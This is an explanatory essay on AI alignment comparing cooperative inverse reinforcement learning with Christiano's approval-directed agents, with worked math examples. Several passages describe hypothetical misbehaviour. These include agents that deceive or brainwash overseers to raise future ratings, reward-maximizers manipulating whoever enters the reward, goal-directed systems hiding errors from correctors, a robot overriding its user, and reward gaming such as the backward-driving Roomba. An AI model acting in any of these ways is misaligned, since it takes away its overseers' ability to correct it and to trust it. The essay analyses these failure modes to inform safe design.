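# Where human values sit in assistance games and approval-directed agents

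## Knowing a person's values and being motivated by them

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns human values, which raise two problems that are easy to confuse. A system has to learn what a person wants or cares about, and something has to make it act on what it has learned. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. People, too, can know what someone wants without being motivated to act on it, or want to help someone without knowing what that person wants.

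A butler may know his employer's tastes exactly, including the wine she likes, the temperature she prefers in her bedroom and the cousin she can't stand. He may use this knowledge to run the house to her liking, or he may not care and run it to suit himself. He may also use it against her, by serving her favourite wine on the evening he asks for a loan or by selling the silver she never looks at. A test of how well he knows her tastes would not show which of these he would do.

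The butler's value knowledge is what he believes about what his employer wants or cares about. His motivation, or objective, is the quantity or rule by which he chooses among his actions. A little notation shows how they come apart. Let θ (the Greek letter theta) stand for her tastes, b(θ) for the probability he gives to each version of them, and U(a, θ) for how good he finds the result of action a if her tastes are θ. He takes the action that makes this sum largest, added up over every version of her tastes that he thinks possible:

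Σ b(θ) · U(a, θ)

An agent's belief b represents what it knows about a person's values, and its utility function U represents what motivates it. The loyal butler's U is his employer's satisfaction. The indifferent butler's U does not vary with θ, so his knowledge of her values does not affect what he does. The crook's U varies with θ but measures his own gain, so the better he knows her values, the worse he is for her.

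In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) defines the field's goal in a way that separates knowing what a person wants from being motivated by it. He calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He argues that an assistant who learns everything about the operator will make fewer mistakes but will be no more aligned than before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made the converse point in a 2017 technical agenda. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but understanding the process that made them has not changed what they want, and they still use contraceptives.

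Matthew Barnett quotes that passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) and adds a step between understanding human values and caring about them, which is supplying a function that people can consult for the value of any outcome. A system could understand values without supplying this function, since it might lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, came close to supplying it, because its answers sorted good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person would. He thinks MIRI's researchers had expected this to be harder, but they dispute his account of their expectations. Neither side takes GPT-4's good answers as proof that it cares about human values.

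This literature uses "values" loosely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, found that most of them never define the term and use "preferences" in its place. In the formal work below, θ likewise encodes what a person prefers, which may not include everything she values.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the designs use terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

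A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. The designer sets the numbers and hopes that an agent that maximizes them will do what the designer had in mind. The idea that rewards can express goals in this way is usually called the reward hypothesis (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). According to Quanta Magazine, a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hits on the front bumper, and it started driving backward.

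A policy is the rule, or trained network, that turns what an agent observes into actions. "Suck where there is dirt, otherwise roll on" is a policy for a vacuum cleaner. Which policy is best depends on the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which the designer rewards the act of cleaning up dirt, and the best policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt.

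A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as having four parts: the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. For the vacuum cleaner, the state is its position and the location of the dirt, the actions are movement and suction, and the probabilities account for the chance that a wheel slips on the rug.

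In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on partial evidence. *The development of an adaptive upper-limb stroke rehabilitation robotic system* describes one that researchers built to help people with dementia wash their hands. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel, and the system estimates how far they have got and prompts the next step if they need it.

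A Bayesian belief is the set of probabilities that such an agent assigns to whatever it cannot see, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose a kitchen robot starts by giving a 50 per cent probability each to Anna preferring coffee and preferring tea. It assumes that a coffee lover reaches for the coffee tin on nine mornings in ten and a tea lover on two in ten. If Anna reaches for the coffee tin one morning, the robot raises its probability that she prefers coffee to about 82 per cent, and if she does so again the next morning, to about 95 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) explains that this belief contains everything from the agent's past that the best policy needs, although computing it exactly is infeasible for most sizeable problems.

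Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extracts a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. A robot that watches Anna grind beans every morning might infer that coffee has a high reward for her. But many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and Anna may grind the beans because she likes the smell.

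IRL gives the robot knowledge of a person's values but doesn't specify what to do with it. Giving the robot the inferred reward function as its own would make it want the wrong thing. Anna's behaviour shows that she wants coffee, so the robot would want coffee too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee"; they want it to want Anna to have her coffee.

### The person's reward or the person's verdict

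Their remedy is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ, which determines that reward. In the notation of the butler example, the designers set U equal to the person's reward function and leave b for the robot to work out. The objective stays fixed while the robot's belief about θ changes.

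An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects an overseer, the person whose judgement guides it, to rate highest. It doesn't need θ, only a prediction of how she would rate each action, and her values influence it through those ratings. Christiano uses the term "act-based" for these agents and others that follow a person's short-term preferences over the agents' actions.

On most days the two kinds of household robot would do the same things. Suppose there are three dirty cups on Anna's desk, one of them still warm. The robot in the assistance game weighs how much she is likely to care about a clear desk against the chance that she has not finished her coffee. The approval-directed robot predicts how she would rate "take the cups away". Both probably take the two cold cups and leave the warm one.

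The two designs reflect different views of which part of the problem is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their problem with the economist's principal–agent problem, in which an employer must find incentives for an employee who has his own desires. They argue that artificial agents have no such desires, so misalignment comes entirely from the gap in information, and anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. For Christiano, the urgent part is getting the AI to try to do what the person wants, because an AI that tries can work at finding out what that is, as a good assistant would. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether engineers can install an objective as directly as the assistance game assumes. The mathematics of the game cannot settle this, because the game begins after the objective has been installed.

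### Three questions for any design

Designs differ in many details, but three questions bring out how each of them handles a person's values:

1. Does information about values enter as an objective, as a belief or as a score?
2. If that information is wrong, can the person's later word correct it?
3. When the agent thinks the person is mistaken, whose verdict decides the action?

Information about a person's values enters as an objective when the designer copies an inferred reward function into the agent as its own goal. If the person wants coffee, a robot built this way will want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the information enters as a belief about how to reach a goal the robot already has. It enters as a score when the agent receives only a number for each action or output, and an agent can use that score in different ways. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed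 agents”, for IDA skeptics*, drawing on an earlier discussion by Abram Demski, describes an agent that maximizes the evaluation a person will give in the future. Such an agent has a reason to deceive or brainwash her. If her present judgement determines each plan's score instead, the plan to brainwash her scores low and the agent drops it.

Errors are hardest to correct when the robot has copied a person's objective as its own. Once the robot wants coffee for itself, it can learn from Anna's protest that she has switched to tea, but this gives it no reason to change its goal. A robot that instead has beliefs about what Anna wants can treat her protest as evidence and update, under two conditions. First, it must still be able to learn from her. In the version of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split into a learning phase and a deployment phase, the robot learns nothing further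 about θ once deployment begins. Second, it must have given the truth some probability to start with. If it was certain from the outset that nobody likes cold coffee, then under Bayes' rule the probability that Anna likes it stays at zero, whatever she says.

How easily an approval score can be corrected depends on where it comes from. If Anna rates each action herself, she can rate differently tomorrow. But no one can rate the millions of small plans that a busy agent would consider, so in practice, as Byrnes points out, a learned model has to rate them in her place. If she then changes her mind, the agent will keep acting on outdated ratings until someone retrains the model.

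A user's disagreement tests a design more severely than her ignorance does. Suppose the employer orders the oysters and the butler can smell that they are spoiled. A loyal butler tells her, and in most cases she is glad to be corrected. The two designs differ when she listens and still wants the oysters. In an assistance game, her order is strong evidence about θ, but a robot sufficiently sure of its own estimate can override her. An approval-directed agent serves the oysters if it expects her to rate that highest. In an essay on act-based agents on Arbital, Christiano accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their user. He also thinks this is part of what makes them safe, since even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an action that kills them.

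### What each kind of evidence can show

A design's definition stipulates its objective. For example, an assistance game is defined so that the robot's payoff is the human's reward, and no experiment could refute that. But a definition cannot show that any existing machine satisfies it. Christiano calls his own definition of alignment extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system.

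Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that each CIRL game has a best pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. This is a strong result about what the robot needs to know, but it describes the best that human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her own θ. The researchers concede that nobody can program a real person to follow her half of the plan.

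In a simulation, unlike in any study of real people, researchers can know the true values. In the same paper, the experimenters drew 500 random sets of reward parameters for a robot on a grid and compared two simulated humans. One went straight for the highest reward, while the other chose a route that would also teach the robot where rewards lay. The robot that had watched the second human lost less reward through its mistakes about θ, and the experimenters could measure the loss exactly because they had set θ themselves. They had also written the human's behaviour and the robot's objective, so an experiment of this kind can show how well knowledge of values passes from one program to another, but it assumes the robot's motivation rather than testing it.

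Nobody writes b or U for a trained language model, so researchers have to infer both from its behaviour. One approach is to compare the values a model states with those its choices express. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models and 55 people a standard values questionnaire and a set of scenarios drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. Stated values and choices matched only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the rate at which GPT-4o's actions matched its stated values fell from 0.45 to 0.42 when it reasoned step by step first.

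These figures are consistent with the picture of a butler who knows a person's values but does not act on them. They are also consistent with a poor questionnaire, since the people scored little better than the models. An online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a bolder claim based on a similar case, in which ChatGPT egged on people in psychosis even though its answers condemn doing so. The supplement concludes that a model's admirable statements do not reveal which drives determine its behaviour. The case supports that conclusion but does not show what the drives are. Christiano warns against inferring them from the training objective. Contraception illustrates why, since evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but people are not trying to maximize it.

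## The assistance game

The designers of an assistance game fix the robot's objective when they write the rules, but the robot lacks information about the person. Most of the theory concerns how the robot gets that information and how much computation this takes.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of the assistance game. In one test case, a computer user clicks through folders to reach a file while an assistant watches her clicks and can offer shortcuts. Fern and colleagues call this a hidden-goal Markov decision process, because the assistant can see everything in the task except the person's goal. The assistant shares her objective. The model represents the person as a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action she might take in a given state with a given goal. This policy can include mistakes, but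 it takes no account of what the assistant has learned, so she would never open a folder just to show where she is heading.

The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 makes the person a second player.

### The parts of the game

A CIRL game has eight parts, which the table illustrates with a cooking game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used this game to test faster ways of solving CIRL games. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The person cannot tell the robot which dish she wants.

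| Part | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Aᴴ | The person's possible actions | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | The same |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | The amounts go up by what the two prepared |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which only the person sees | Sandwich or soup |
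| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 for the meal she wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | Nothing ready, both meals equally likely |
| γ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | A lower γ favours a quicker meal |

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the true θ.

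The robot's policy takes in only the history of states and actions. The robot maximizes total reward but does not observe the reward, so it cannot find out what the person wants by trying things and reading its score. It has to learn from what she does. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the values that θ might take.

### Why the person teaches and the robot learns

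Neither player gets a separate reward for teaching or learning, but both can increase the reward the players share. When the person prepares an ingredient, she changes the meal and also what the robot believes, which affects what it prepares next. Unlike someone who cooks as if she were alone, a person who considers the robot's belief will sometimes accept a slower start to help it understand what she wants.

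Malik and colleagues computed the best pair of policies for the cooking game. The robot starts on the meat, which both recipes need. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because otherwise she would have prepared tomatoes. They compared this with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person chose at random among the ingredients that would suit her if she were alone. Those policies failed to make the right meal up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

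The robot has a similar reason to learn. Better information about θ lets it choose better actions later, so it will give up some immediate reward to get it. If it can ask questions, it does so whenever it expects the answer to be worth more than the time the question takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that asks about an unfamiliar button on the coffee machine. They also imagine a person who shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, which she would have no reason to do if she only wanted a cup of coffee. In CIRL, the robot's learning matters only for what it adds to the person's reward, whereas earlier research on optimal teaching made the learner's progress the goal.

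Real people might not teach the robot they work with. Malik and colleagues found some evidence that people do, but they describe their pilot study as very preliminary.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a game small enough to solve by hand. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward for p paperclips and q staples is

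θp + (1 − θ)q

The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then takes a single turn and makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Before it sees her choice, it treats every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose the robot assumes that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. She makes two staples. The robot now believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, so the mean is 1/6. Only this mean affects its choice, because the reward is linear in θ, so the average reward over the range equals the reward at the average θ. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, while 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The robot makes staples, as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6. It would prefer the even split only if the mean were above 4/9.

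Most work on IRL assumes instead that the person is an expert who does whatever earns her the most at that moment. She makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, and one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that assumes this and sees her make two staples infers that θ averages 1/4, and it still makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

Now consider a person whose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. As Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out, her two items determine what the robot makes, so she is really choosing between three totals:

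| She makes | The robot makes | Total | Worth to her at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 45.08 |

If only her own turn counted, she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, against 1 for one of each. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, and she prefers the mixture it makes in response to one of each. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. It is her best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's replies are still best when she plays this way, so neither player has a reason to change.

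An expert's demonstration is therefore not always the best lesson, even for a robot that expects an expert. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. In this game, teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3 averaged over all values of θ, because it helps only people whose θ is near the middle. Teaching mattered more in the paper's navigation experiment, where the robot had several reward parameters to learn.

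### Why the robot's belief is enough

When two cooperating players each have private information, finding their best joint plan is usually extremely hard. Each player has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the computation can grow doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier to solve because the only private information is θ, which the person sees once, at the start.

The proof replaces the two players with a single coordinator who sees every state and action but not θ. At each step she tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to her own θ. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies, and the two players can carry out any coordinator's plan, so the best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair. Since the coordinator cannot see θ, her problem is a POMDP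 with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and θ.

As in any POMDP, a belief about the hidden state captures everything relevant from the past. Here the state of the world is visible, so the belief is only about θ. The robot can compute this belief from what it has seen, and it needs to remember nothing else. The person saw the same history, so she can work out the robot's belief and know what it still needs to learn.

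The robot can update its belief correctly only if it knows which rule the person is following. In the office-supplies game, two staples implied a mean θ of 1/6 under one rule and 1/4 under another. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the person's whole policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

An example in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows how badly the players can misunderstand each other. A person demonstrates a route in a place where lava plays no part, and the robot must then choose between a place with lava and one without. Some people like lava and others dislike it equally strongly. If several routes are equally good, the players could agree that one means "I like lava" and another means "I don't", which would let the person signal her preference without losing any reward. They could also agree on the reverse, and both agreements are optimal.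 But if the person follows one and the robot follows the other, the robot heads for the lava exactly when she dislikes it. The robot is still trying to maximize her reward, but it has a false belief about what she likes.

### What it costs to solve the game

Finding the best assistant is hard even when the person is not a player. Fern and colleagues proved that their hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof relies on people whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until it is too late to help, and they concede that such cases are unrealistic.

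In CIRL the coordinator also has to choose a rule for the person. With two recipes and four possible actions there are 4² = 16 rules, and the robot's four actions bring the coordinator's options to 64 at each step. With ten recipes there would be more than four million options. The general formula is |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|.

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential term. A POMDP planner works backwards from the last step, so when it considers a plan for an earlier step, it already knows how the robot would respond to anything the person might do. Since she knows θ, the planner can work out which action she would choose for each θ and discard every other rule. Let σ be a plan that consists of the robot's action r now and, for each action h by the person, a follow-up plan v(h). If the state s includes θ, the value of the plan is

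V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ · max over h of [ Σ T(s, h, r, s′) · V(v(h), s′) ]

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is a version of the Bellman update, the standard rule that values a step by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The maximum represents the person choosing her best action in the light of her own θ. The planner itself now chooses only among the robot's actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the robot's policy is still optimal. Replacing the maximum with a weighted average covers a person who is only roughly rational.

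The new method is much faster. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues add that these problems are still far from the real world, where states are continuous and have many dimensions.

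A planner of this kind needs a description of the game and of how the person chooses. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two players could instead learn to cooperate over many rounds. They acknowledge that earlier methods, including the 2018 update and a 2025 system called AssistanceZero, perform well in tests, but those methods had no proof that they would learn to play well. In their version of the game, θ can change from round to round. The person sees it and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant observes.

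They measure success by assistance regret. For a chosen fraction α, this is

α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies could have earned over the same rounds) − (what the players earned)

With α = 1, the regret would be the full shortfall from the best fixed pair. The paper sets α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over T rounds, the algorithms' regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the players earn on average at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy through a string of actions, the bound improves to about √T.

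The person's program plans for both players and changes its plan rarely. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the person can take, and each learner tracks which reply has been getting the most reward. The assistant only needs to know two things about the game: its own possible actions and the rewards it receives.

The factor of 63 per cent is a limit on any efficient algorithm. Suppose Anna can signal to her kitchen robot only by ringing a bell once or twice, and the robot can serve any of fifty breakfast trays, each of which satisfies some of her possible cravings. The robot can answer two signals with at most two different trays, so the best it can do is find the two that together satisfy the most cravings. A computer could check every pair, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as signals and trays are added. This is the maximum coverage problem, and in 1998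 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game like Anna's. They conclude that no efficient algorithm can beat the factor in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Anna and the robot share a goal and ringing the bell takes no effort, so the difficulty doesn't come from their motives. The limit describes the worst case, and players may do much better in an ordinary game.

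The guarantee assumes that nothing the players do affects what the person will want next. If an adversary chose each preference after watching them play a game with four possible preferences and three signals, they would fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a quarter of a point per round, however long they played. The guarantee also does not cover a person whose tastes respond to her assistant, though she is not an adversary.

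### Objective, belief and correction

In the ideal game, the robot's objective is the person's values, and the robot holds a belief about what they are. But a program can play well without one. The assistant that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed never estimates θ. It gets a number after each action and favours the replies that have scored well. This does no harm inside the game, because the number is by definition the person's true reward. In a real kitchen, the number would have to come from a source such as Anna's rating of her breakfast, and the assistant would be learning to raise her ratings.

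During the 2016 game, the person can correct the robot's belief through anything she does, as long as the robot interprets her actions by the right rule. A change of mind is harder to convey, because θ never changes during the game. If Anna switches from sandwiches to soup, the robot will treat her tomatoes as evidence about a preference it assumes she has had all along. If it also assumes that she never makes mistakes, there may be no value of θ that fits everything she has done, and Bayes' rule is then undefined. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a cautious response, in which the robot loses confidence and chooses not to act when it sees actions that are very unlikely under all its hypotheses.

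In the ideal game, the person knows θ, sees the whole state and plays her half of the best pair of policies. The robot has no reason to think her mistaken, so the question of whose verdict decides in that case hardly arises. They can disagree only if she makes mistakes, as the person does in the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which she can turn the robot off. The robot then acts on its own estimate of her reward. In the office-supplies game, if the robot knew that she often picked up the wrong wire, it would shift its estimate of θ less when she made two staples, and if she made the mistake often enough, it would make 50 of each.

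## Approval-directed and act-based agents

An approval-directed agent acts on its estimate of how a person would rate each action, whereas the robot in an assistance game acts on its own estimate of what she wants. In the essay *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano describes an overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts approval-directed agents with systems that try to reach a goal.

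If Hugh rates actions from 0 to 1, Arthur chooses the action a that makes this sum largest, added up over every rating r that he might give:

Σ P(r | a) · r

This sum, unlike the butler's, does not contain θ. Arthur may still learn a great deal about Hugh's tastes, since knowing them helps it predict his ratings.

Hugh rates actions, not outcomes, and in *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up essay, Christiano explains why this makes Hugh's job easier. Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows to judge an action well enough to guide him. Judging a whole possible future, which might last billions of years, would require Hugh to decide what kind of society he wants and learn more than humanity yet knows. Suppose Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence and time to think,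 even though a long enough investigation would show which one does. If Hugh does this at least as carefully as Arthur could, predicting Hugh's rating is as useful to Arthur as predicting where the diamond is.

### Learning approval from examples

How Arthur could estimate the ratings depends on what its programmers have to work with. If they had a system that could put a probability on any sentence in ordinary language, they could ask it what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate the action. Christiano also considers a harder case, in which they have only a program that learns from labelled examples. Arthur then repeats four steps:

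1. It predicts the approval for each available action, using its observations and the ratings it has so far.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. It records what its sensors show next.
4. If Hugh enters a rating, Arthur updates its predictions. He can rate any action at any past moment, including one that Arthur did not take.

Suppose Anna's kitchen robot clears away a warm cup at ten in the morning. That evening she rates taking the cup 0.2 and leaving it 0.9. The next day the robot predicts a lower rating for clearing a warm cup, so it leaves the cup.

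A clever enough Arthur would realize that "approval" means whatever Hugh types in later. Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that plans to maximize its reward. AIXI would have a reason to manipulate the person who enters the reward. Christiano argues that Arthur would not try to, because it takes the action with the highest predicted rating at each step and does not plan to raise later ratings. He adds that Arthur's predictions depend partly on its own behaviour, which may affect what Hugh types. He would not use this version where the stakes are high.

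Christiano later sketched a version that programmers could build with existing machine learning. The system usually just acts, but it occasionally submits a proposed action to a person, who scores it from −1 to 1 with help from other AI assistants. Training pushes the system towards the actions that the person would score highest if asked.

Training on scores does not guarantee that the system will follow Arthur's procedure. In the 2014 essay, Christiano warned that agents that win high approval in tests might not seek approval in general. He doubted then that a search that judged agents only by their behaviour could find an approval-directed one. He later thought it probably could, but still made the question one of his research priorities.

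### How the overseer should rate

Arthur's attitude to risk depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing if it drives across, and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, and staying put is best if it isn't. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge.

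Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to rate an action by whether it was best given what Arthur knew. Hugh would then rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Arthur doesn't know that, so it would expect a low rating for crossing. The other is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a crossing that ends in the river and 0.995 for staying put. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put is now rated higher. With these ratings, Arthur would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 0.5 per cent.

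To choose 0.995, Hugh has to decide how much he minds a delay compared with a disaster. In an assistance game, θ would contain that information. Arthur can get it only from Hugh's ratings, so a crude scale loses it even if Hugh always ranks the actions correctly.

### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. Christiano concludes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less capable of the two. A chess program built this way would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

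Such an agent is still useful because Hugh doesn't have to do the rating himself. Many copies of Arthur can predict what he would say. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can rate smaller steps too. If he rated how the chess program explores possible continuations, and not just its final move, he could in effect think carefully about each of billions of small decisions. Christiano argues that the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh.

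This argument assumes that Arthur can predict what a much better-informed Hugh would say. Byrnes points out that a learned imitation of today's overseer has no more knowledge than she does. If an AI working on nanotechnology considered a plan involving an unfamiliar physical effect, the imitation could not judge whether the plan was any good. How much this limits the agent depends on what the overseer requires before she approves a step. She could approve only the steps that would help her finish the task herself. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents with an overseer's approval, describes this as one of the safest options and also the most restrictive.

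Christiano proposes improving the overseer and the agent together. Hugh, the human overseer, starts with a simple agent that he can judge. That agent then either advises him as he rates a more capable agent or oversees the more capable agent itself. Christiano relates this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "indirect normativity", which is describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. Nobody has to start by defining an overseer wise enough to judge the whole future, but the simple overseers must be able to recognize improvements and must approve of the move to more powerful overseers. Iterated amplification, Christiano's later method for training AI systems with the help of earlier ones, is an attempt to make this process work in practice.

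### When something goes wrong

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". Suppose Hugh is apathetic and looks only superficially at proposed actions. Arthur will do sloppy work, and Hugh will probably notice. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. Arthur would hide a mistake only if Hugh's ratings favoured hiding it.

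The argument is weaker if the programmers specify the wrong overseer. An intelligent overseer who wasn't Hugh would have reason to approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, since Hugh would otherwise notice the problem and fix it. Christiano thinks a botched description of Hugh would be unlikely to pick out another mind as capable as Hugh's. Christiano worries more about learning from examples, where someone else might enter false ratings.

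Approval-direction also commits the designers to very little in advance. A goal-directed AI might keep a wrong goal, a bad decision theory or poor starting probabilities for as long as it runs. Arthur can change any of these if Hugh would approve, and will look for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to. But this makes Arthur's design only as stable as Hugh's judgement. Hugh can approve changes to how Arthur makes decisions and even the choice of a new overseer, so a manipulator could gain lasting control by getting him to approve one bad replacement.

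In the follow-up essay, Christiano applies the same reasoning to correction by the user. Suppose Hugh tells an agent to shut down, but the agent believes it could serve him better by staying on. The agent still shuts down if Hugh would rate that higher than staying on. Similarly, an agent that could learn more about Hugh by taking his brain apart would not do so, because it could easily predict that he would object. Christiano acknowledges that this gives the agent no better way to doubt its own reasoning, and it leaves that problem to the overseer.

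### Approval inside the agent

Arthur might pursue goals of its own when predicting Hugh's ratings. For example, it might perform a calculation because it expects the result to improve its prediction. Christiano says that probably the most important open question in his proposal is whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without internal goal-directed behaviour.

His solution is to make the internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. This could also stop Arthur from exploiting Hugh's mistakes. Suppose Hugh would rate an action highly only because he misunderstands it. An agent that searched for the highest rating might find that action and take it. An internally approval-directed agent would avoid the search, because Hugh would not approve of looking for actions he misunderstands.

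In follow-up work, Christiano states the choice more exactly. Let V(a) be how good the overseer would, on reflection, consider action a. Designers could judge every internal step by its effect on V(a) for the final action. Or they could define a separate function Vᵢ for each internal decision i, which ranks the options for that decision as V ranks actions. Christiano prefers separate functions, but admits that if they capture too little about each step, the system may in effect optimize the final action. He thinks this would be tolerable, since V would give a bad final action a low score.

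An approval-directed agent can't check whether Hugh would approve of every step it takes, because checking itself requires steps such as moving data from one part of the processor to another. The program takes those steps because they are its next instructions. Christiano replies that goal-directed programs also run on instructions and rules of thumb that don't refer to their goals. In both kinds of system, programmers or training select the rules for their overall effect. He also expects data to be a problem, since examples of causes and their effects are much more common than examples of what a user approves of.

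Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects two kinds of doubt about whether approval-directed agents really differ from goal-directed ones. An approval-directed agent still maximizes something, so it may turn out to be an ordinary goal-directed agent. And if the best way to predict the overseer involves creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, those processes might eventually take it over. Christiano's answers, as Rice understands them, include having an overseer much smarter than the agent being trained and rating single actions. A series of actions that ended in brainwashing Hugh, the overseer, would need his approval at every step. Rice notes that this protection depends on what counts as one action, and that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action.

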